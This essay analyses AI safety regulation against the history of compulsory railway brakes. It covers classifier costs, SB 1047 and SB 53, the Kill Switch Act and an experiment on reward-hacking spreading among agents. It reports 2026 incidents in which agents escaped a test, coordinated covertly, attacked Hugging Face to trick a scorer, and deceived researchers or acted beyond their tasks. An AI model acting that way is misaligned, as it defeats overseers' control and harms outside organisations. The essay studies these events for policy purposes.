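*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

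Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the first version. They all worked at Anthropic, so this is a developer's own admission that cost helped hold back a safeguard that worked.

The first version was expensive because separate language models had to read every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost in two main steps. First, they had a small classifier read everything and pass the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so the average check cost about 43 per cent (1/3 + 1/10) as much as using the large one every time.

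They then replaced the small classifier with a probe. The probe takes numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results, which needs hardly any computing.

The finished system added about 1 per cent to computing and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. The 1 per cent figure is consistent with the other published figures. The first version added 23.7 per cent, an intermediate version added 1.5 times as much as the first, and the finished system added about a fortieth as much as the intermediate one, which gives 23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9 per cent. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the cost of the safeguard would have fallen from $237 million to about $10 million.

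Developing the system also took staff and time. The paper lists 29 authors, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. But Anthropic pays for this work once and can then use the result on every conversation, so in that respect a classifier is more like an airbag than train control.

Anthropic measured its own product, and these classifiers deal with only one kind of misuse. Monitoring thousands of agents for unexpected behaviour may cost much more. Even so, the figures show an AI safeguard's initial cost can be a poor guide to its cost a year later.

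### What delay costs

A safety test can cost a company more than a safeguard does if it stops the company from selling a product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers did not wait long for a newer model.

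This is only weak evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety. Customers would not have wanted an agent that used their apps without permission, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold it back. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI held back a model customers liked, because the model had failed a safety test they did not care about.

Pauses in training cost money too, because the computers lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If the work OpenAI stopped on 20 September had been using $10 billion of equipment with a four-year working life, eleven idle days would have wasted about $75 million, unless the company found other work for the machines. That is a large sum, but a company able to buy such equipment could afford it.

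### The objections to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best case for studying objections to a required safety feature, because it would have made a "full shutdown" compulsory for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The shutdown would have stopped the training, the model and any copies under the developer's control. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would also have required developers to write a safety plan and take steps to prevent catastrophic misuse. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called these duties "not onerous".

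The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that OpenAI and Meta opposed it. California's main business associations also opposed the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies put most of the objections in one document, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024). They complained of "high compliance costs" but gave no estimate. Their stronger objection was that a developer might be liable for harm done with a modified copy of its model, even if it had nothing to do with the changes. They compared this to holding an engine's designer liable for every car that anyone might build around it.

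The committee's analysis had already given them good evidence. An early version of the bill left the original developer responsible for a modified copy of its model unless someone had retrained it beyond a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. But OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), and leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. A stranger could therefore change a model using about one 65-millionth as much text as its original training, and the developer would still be responsible. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against retraining up to that limit.

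The best reply to the *Floor Alert* is that the bill required only "reasonable care". A court could have found that a developer had taken reasonable care even if a stranger later misused its model. But nobody knew how courts would apply that standard to a new technology, so the companies had some reason to worry.

The shutdown duty most worried people who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would affect open-source developers "dramatically", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). To address the shutdown problem, the committee had proposed amendments in June that limited the duty to copies the developer controlled and allowed the developer to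 build the shutdown into its computers instead of the model.

In August the *Floor Alert* still attacked the "kill switch" and a rule that would make cloud companies check their customers' identities. It said both would violate customers' privacy. That complaint applies to the identity checks but has little to do with a developer's ability to stop its own model.

#### Competition with other countries

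The *Floor Alert* also argued that the bill would help other countries dominate AI, including some "which may not play by the same rules". It did not name China, but China is the rival American companies usually have in mind. The argument is serious because a safety rule that slows down only the companies that obey it may leave the most advanced models with developers who take less care, which would make the world less safe.

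How much a rule would slow a company depends on what it requires. According to a projection cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the computing used to train some models will grow a hundredfold between 2026 and 2030, or tenfold every two years. At that rate, a company that needs a fraction *c* more computing for the same result because of a safeguard falls 2 × log₁₀(1 + *c*) years behind an unregulated rival. Needing 23.7 per cent more computing would put it 67 days behind, and needing 1 per cent more would put it about three days behind.

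Anthropic's percentages are for running a model, not training it, so these delays only show the scale. A shutdown system does little until someone uses it and probably needs less computing than a classifier. Competition is therefore a weak objection to requiring such a system, though a stronger one to rules that would make a company stop work for months.

Chinese developers also face rules, but these mostly control content, so they may do little to slow the training of more capable models.

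#### Small firms and unproven methods

Some opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would give the largest companies an unfair advantage. Wiener replied that it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one (Ghaffary, 2024), and few small firms spend that much.

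The critics' better argument was that the bill could hurt small firms it didn't apply to. Many small firms build products on models that larger companies give away, and they would suffer if liability led those companies to stop publishing their models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, also said that the bill would harm American innovation. Her start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), so she had a business interest as well as expertise.

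Other researchers objected that the bill relied on methods that did not yet work. CalChamber (2024) quoted a statement in which they called forecasting AI risks and assessing models' capabilities unscientific. The Chamber had found a clear example in an early version of the bill, which exempted a developer that could show its model would not be dangerous, but required it to do so before training the model, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption.

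This objection is strong against a duty to predict what a model could do, but much weaker against a duty to be able to shut the model down, because an inspector can order a shutdown and time it.

#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. The bill identified dangerous models by their size and cost, but Newsom (2024) thought smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous and that the bill could give people a false sense of security. He also said the bill applied strict standards to even the simplest uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

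The committee had admitted that size was an imperfect guide, since models above the computing threshold might turn out to be harmless and smaller ones might become dangerous. It had therefore proposed letting a state office change the threshold, starting in 2027. That would have dealt with part of Newsom's complaint, but not with his preference for rules based on how people use a system.

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 did not mention the shutdown requirement. That requirement failed with the rest of the bill, as the clause on brakes did in 1884. A short bill requiring only a shutdown system would have avoided most of the objections to SB 1047.

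### The bills that followed

Newsom asked a group that included Li to recommend a new approach, and the group's report became the basis for SB 53. Anthropic supported the new bill. It would have preferred a federal law but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill and wanted a national policy instead.

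Some of the same organizations opposed SB 53, which required no particular device, so the cost of a shutdown system cannot have been their only concern. A company that sells its models everywhere has a good reason to prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. But Congress had not passed one, so the organizations' position would have left California with no law in the meantime. Wiener had told OpenAI in 2024 that he too would ideally leave the matter to Congress.

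The legislature weakened SB 53 to meet the objections. According to the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, which answered much of the concern about small firms. By September, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were asking only for further changes, while Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill.

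At the end of October 2026, New York legislators proposed a much stronger law than the state's RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would check companies' safety practices, and that a state office could limit the computing power companies use to train models and automate research. The attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities. The bill would cover only companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so the objection about small firms hardly applies to them directly.

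Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, said that companies were developing models faster than anyone was learning to make them safe. He also complained that outside researchers got only a few days and limited information to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

The competition objection is much stronger against a limit on computing than against a shutdown system. If the state halved the computing a company could use for training, the company would, by the same formula, fall about seven months behind an unrestricted rival. Supporters might accept that delay to give safety research time to catch up, but they would have to show that companies elsewhere would not take the lead.

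The European Union's trouble with technical standards for stop buttons is a version of the objection that the methods are unproven, though it is more about how to show compliance than about whether a stop button can work.

### Marks that the next company must keep

A provenance mark records that an AI system made an image, recording or piece of text. Some marks are metadata, which is extra information stored in the file. Others are watermarks, which are small changes to the content that people do not notice but software can detect. A website that converts or resizes an image may remove the metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive, but it is useful only if the website has software that can read it.

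The maker of an AI system therefore cannot make provenance marks work without help from other firms. Suppose that 30 of every 100 images on a website come from AI systems. If 80 per cent of those arrive with a readable mark, the site has 76 unmarked images, of which 6 come from AI. A visitor who sees no mark can be fairly confident that the image is not from AI. If other websites had removed half of those marks along the way, 18 of the 88 unmarked images would come from AI, about one in five, and a missing mark would be much weaker evidence that an image is not from AI.

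A website that keeps the mark on AI-generated content without reading it is like a railway carriage with a plain pipe and no brake. The website gets no protection from the mark, but the next company can still use it. The website's incentive is also like that of a railway deciding whether to fit a neighbour's brake, because much of the benefit goes to others. China's labelling rules address this by giving platforms duties too.

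### Agents from different makers

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents that build on one another's work. If the agents come from different makers, one maker's agents might undermine another's safeguards. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads between them. He fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80 per cent of the agents ran on one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

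Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The agents' instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

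Rejecting the cheats helped but did not stop the cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat showed the next agent how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task, and Vaid tested only programming problems.

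The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so its true rate of copying is unlikely to be above about 3.5 per cent. But Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a customer cannot rely on a model just because of who made it.

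Vaid did not directly test teams of agents from different makers, but a simple calculation shows that one small supplier could expose nearly half of a network to cheating. Suppose a tenth of the agents in a large network come from a maker whose agents always cheat, and each agent sees the work of six others chosen at random. The chance that an agent sees the work of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent.

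An agent that resists cheating would still be useful in such a network, because it can follow the rules whatever the other agents do. A continuous brake, by contrast, needs a working connection through every carriage. The honest agent is less able to protect the others. When one warned its team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of the other agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

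The company running the team can best prevent this. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which the company can set up without any agreement between the makers.

### Can one company hold back the rest?

The London and North Western could affect other railways through its carriages and its dealings with the Board of Trade. AI developers depend less on each other technically. A developer can add a classifier or a shutdown system to its own models whatever its competitors do, although provenance marks need other companies' help.

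Competition for customers could still discourage a careful company from adding safety features. Users may leave for a rival whose model refuses fewer requests or comes out sooner. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about one extra request in 260, which regular users might well have noticed. The second version refused about one harmless request in 2,000, which is unlikely to drive many users away.

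Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". This is a sensible reason for a law, because a company loses nothing to its rivals if they must all bear the same cost. But Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's cancelled release show that companies sometimes act on safety before the law makes their rivals do the same, at least when the cost is modest.

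A large company may have more influence over the law than over its rivals' products. The London and North Western's talks about a standard coupling gave the Board of Trade a reason to postpone pressure on every railway. A company that asks a state to wait for Congress can also give it a reason to delay rules for every developer, whatever the company's motive. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but another leading developer supported the bill and the governor signed it. Trade associations had some success in weakening the bill before it passed.

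### How AI developers differ from the railways

No single developer dominates AI. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis found that a small number of large companies led the market, and it listed leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Legislators can therefore find a large developer that already uses a safeguard and cite it as proof that the others could too. The Board of Trade could make the same argument about railway companies by 1883, but it still had to wait six years for its law.

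AI developers can also make changes much faster than the railways could. British railways took about four years after the Act to finish fitting automatic brakes. A developer that runs its models on its own computers can add a tested safeguard to all of them almost at once. It can remove the safeguard just as quickly, for instance to save money or because customers find it annoying. One inspection would therefore prove less about an AI model than about a carriage.

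Open-weight models are the exception, because the developer cannot change or recall downloaded copies. The amendments to SB 1047 therefore excluded such copies from the shutdown duty. The nearest railway equivalent is the privately owned goods wagon, but its owner needed a railway company's engine and track to move it. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a downloaded model without anyone's permission.

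AI companies can also argue that safety features would lose them business to foreign competitors. The London and North Western's directors could not argue this about better brakes, because no French or German railway could have taken their passengers between London and Manchester. Only an agreement between governments would fully answer the AI companies' argument.

AI safety methods are less proven than the automatic brake was after the Newark trials. A train that broke in two behaved much the same way every time, but classifiers have to stop people who keep looking for new ways round them. Cunningham and colleagues reported that expert testers of an intermediate version of their system found jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous questions. Nobody found such a jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing the finished version, but attackers will have far more time.

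## Does it take a disaster to make AI safety features compulsory?

Governments have made some AI safety features compulsory without a disaster, but none of the features now required can stop or contain a frontier model. In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. By early December, these incidents had led to a lawsuit and changes inside the companies involved, but not to any American or European law requiring a new safety feature.

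### Laws passed without a disaster

China and the EU required labels on AI output, and the EU adopted a rule on stop functions for high-risk systems, although no disaster had shown the need for either. California's SB 1047 is stronger evidence that a disaster isn't necessary, because it would have required developers to be able to shut down the largest models. The legislature passed it in 2024, two years before the incidents described below, and only the governor's veto stopped it.

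The laws on companion chatbots are a partial exception. Before New York and California passed them, families had sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers, including a death. This harm happens to one person at a time, so legislators can respond without a large accident. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had hurt children and given adults dangerous medical advice (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

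A law passed without a disaster may be easier to weaken. When the EU postponed its stop-button rule, nobody could point to people who had died because an AI system lacked a stop button. But even a rule that follows disasters can be undone. The US government issued its rule on electronically controlled brakes after several derailments and repealed it three years after issuing it.

### The incidents of 2026

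The most serious incident took place in July, during a test of AI agents' hacking skills at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor investigated it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

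The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered much less severe. Claude had run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's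 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic said these October cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

### What governments did next

The companies responded before governments did, with the pauses and limits on internet access described earlier. In September President Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

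California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

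No court has tested any of this. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones.

The suit relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which might make particular safeguards compulsory for that company without a new statute. The order would not bind other developers, and the case could take years. The civil penalties might be small: 80 violations by each of two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, would total $400,000. However, a court could count violations differently or make OpenAI give up profits.

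The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the exemption applies, the Act does not cover the testing stage, which is when these agents escaped.

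On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His proposal could encourage governments to adopt the same tests, but they would still have to pass their own laws.

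### A bill for a shutdown system

One American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require a working feature. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The draft is dated 13 July, so they had not written it in response.

The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to make rules within 90 days. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident the department could order a company to use these controls. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for disobeying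 an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the testing exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the internet are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

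A shutdown system alone would also have done little good, because OpenAI would not have known to use it in time. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. Better isolation would have kept the agents off the internet, and better monitoring might have ended the attack early, but the bill requires neither.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. It may have a better chance next year, because he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January.

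### Why Armagh led to a law and Bullhouse did not

The number of deaths alone cannot explain why some accidents led to laws. The Bullhouse accident killed 24 people and led to no law, while the Chatsworth collision killed 25 and Congress acted within 34 days. Who the victims were may have mattered more. Many of the dead at Armagh were children on a Sunday school outing, which made it hard for anyone to oppose the bill openly, though the debates do not show how many votes this changed.

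In both cases there was a draft remedy and an official finding in favour of automatic brakes. The finding on Armagh had more effect because an automatic brake would have prevented that accident outright, and because Hicks Beach had already said he would consider acting on the inspector's report, which Hutchinson took 26 days to deliver.

Opposition had also weakened, because many more companies had already paid for the brakes. About 35 per cent of stock met the Board's conditions at the time of Bullhouse, assuming the share rose steadily between the counts of 1880 and 1886. By the time of Armagh, the share was 60 per cent in England, and the London and North Western was converting its trains. If the Armagh disaster had happened in 1879, the companies would probably have fought compulsory brakes harder.

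| | Bullhouse, 1884 | Armagh, 1889 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 24 | 80, many of them children | None |
| Effect the proposed device would have had | Less severe accident | No accident | Probably little without better monitoring |
| Main investigator | Board of Trade inspector | Board of Trade inspector | METR and Redwood Research, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Remedy already drafted | Clause in the government's bill | The Board's conditions of 1877 | AI Kill Switch Act |
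| Result | No law | Law in 79 days | No federal law by early December |

The 79 days after OpenAI's disclosure ended on 8 October. Apart from deaths, the main thing missing from the AI case is an official finding. Greenblatt writes that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and left out whether the safeguards were effective and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were good enough. Hutchinson answered both kinds of question about the Armagh train. California could have made an official finding, but Bonta says that OpenAI gave his office little beyond public material and redacted messages. A state that is suing a company is also a less neutral judge of the cause than an inspector who is not involved in a lawsuit.

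### Will smaller incidents be enough?

Lieu thinks that Congress can act on the evidence it has. He told Bloomberg Government that a shutdown requirement was "a common sense idea" that could pass within weeks. Guterres wants countries to share information about near misses so that they can learn from one another. Their hope is reasonable, because AI incidents leave detailed records and can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. The public is also worried. After the summer's incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited by Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

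Charles Francis Adams, by contrast, predicted in 1879 that it would take a catastrophe to end railways' use of non-automatic brakes. The years between Bullhouse and Armagh support his view. Washington's response so far also supports it, since the September agreement left safety mainly to the companies.

In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how many smaller incidents happen for every disaster (*n*) and the probability that each leads to a law (*p*). The chance that the law comes before the disaster is *np* ÷ (1 + *np*). With 20 incidents per disaster and a 2 per cent chance each time, that is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29 per cent. If better investigations raised the chance per incident to 10 per cent, the result would be 2 ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. This suggests that investigating incidents well can matter as much as having many of them. The model treats incidents as independent and assumes that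 they reveal the same weakness as the eventual disaster, which they may not.

Klaassen and Frazier argue that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The Lieu and Moran bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, but is much vaguer about when the Secretary may act. For example, it covers incidents in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and sets no minimum level of harm for them. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, and a company would have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. But unless the court suspended the order, customers who relied on the model might have to manage without it in the meantime.

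Viscount Sandon and Governor Newsom both argued for waiting for better evidence. Sandon feared freezing a brake design that would soon be out of date, and Newsom wanted rules based on how AI was developing. The events of July give their argument some support, because a law passed in June that required only a shutdown button would not have addressed the failures of isolation and monitoring that let the attack happen and continue. But waiting helps only if someone is gathering the evidence, and the investigators could not examine the safeguards.

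The case against waiting is strongest if the first large disaster leaves no chance to correct the mistake. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After Armagh, Parliament could still fix the brakes on every other train. A country that had lost control of its most capable AI systems might not be able to make a similar correction. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the July agents were pursuing a better test result, which is far from seizing lasting control. But even a small chance of an irreversible disaster is a good reason to require isolation and monitoring early, since these also help against lesser accidents.

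### Ways to shorten the delay

Britain took about three times as long to make automatic brakes compulsory as the railways then took to comply, and AI developers can change their systems much faster than railways could. Measures that bring forward a legal duty are therefore likely to save the most time.

Legislators could now give a regulator the power to order AI safety features, with deadlines, when evidence justifies them. The Act of 1889 worked this way, and Parliament could have passed it in 1877. The Board of Trade could then have issued an order to the Great Northern Railway of Ireland without a new law. But a regulator may not use its powers or may fail to enforce its orders. The Board put off pressing the railways while they discussed couplings, and the Highland Railway ignored its first deadline. Large daily fines would help with enforcement but would not make a timid regulator act,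 so the law could also require it to decide within a fixed time after a serious incident and publish its reasons.

An order should set a performance test and let the company choose the device. The Board's conditions of 1877 did this, unlike the Act of 1868, which depended on an approved device. For AI, an inspector could time a shutdown or hire experts to try to break out of a test environment. Such tests cover only the attempts that inspectors thought of, and agents may find others. Companies could also face a duty before they have detailed guidance on meeting it, because the Kill Switch Act would require the department to make its rules within 90 days but allow it up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. The same problem delayed the EU's rules.

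Compulsory incident reports would show legislators how large the problem is. According to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies after the July attack to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The precedent is the railway returns of 1878, which Adams used to estimate how long railways would take to fit the brakes voluntarily. If Bonta's figures are right, the difference between 80 incidents and 27 shows how much voluntary disclosure can leave out.

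But returns don't require companies to fix anything, and they are hard to compare when companies count differently. Two British railways reported fault rates for the same brake that differed almost elevenfold. Returns are also less useful if the public can't see them. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders could not repeat Adams's calculation. A regulator could publish counts by company and type of incident without revealing technical details that would help an attacker.

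A duty could also begin automatically when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The nearest railway precedent is the block system, which was compulsory on new lines long before Parliament extended it to old ones. A company took on the duty when it opened a line, without further debate. Capability is harder to recognize than a new line, and measuring it can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so a duty triggered by the test results would have come too late. The duty to isolate a model would have to begin before testing and depend on something known in advance, such as the amount of computing used or the previous model's results.

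Helping AI developers pay for safety features is less promising. The Act of 1889 let railways borrow on favourable terms to pay for brakes, partly at the expense of earlier lenders. The largest AI developers do not need such help, and cost does not seem to be their main objection to required safety features. Public money would do more good if it paid for shared trials like those at Newark, which gave every railway the same evidence about which brakes worked. Governments would have to repeat such trials often, because results for one model may not apply to the next.

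Finally, the law could let companies refuse connections from AI systems that lack the required safeguards. The American Act of 1893 gave railroads a similar right to refuse cars whose brakes did not work with their own. A bank or website could refuse agents whose developer had not passed an independent test, so developers would lose business if they delayed meeting the requirements. Companies would need a reliable way to identify each agent's developer, and a dominant firm could abuse the right to shut out competitors. The right to refuse connections would also not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they did not request permission to connect.
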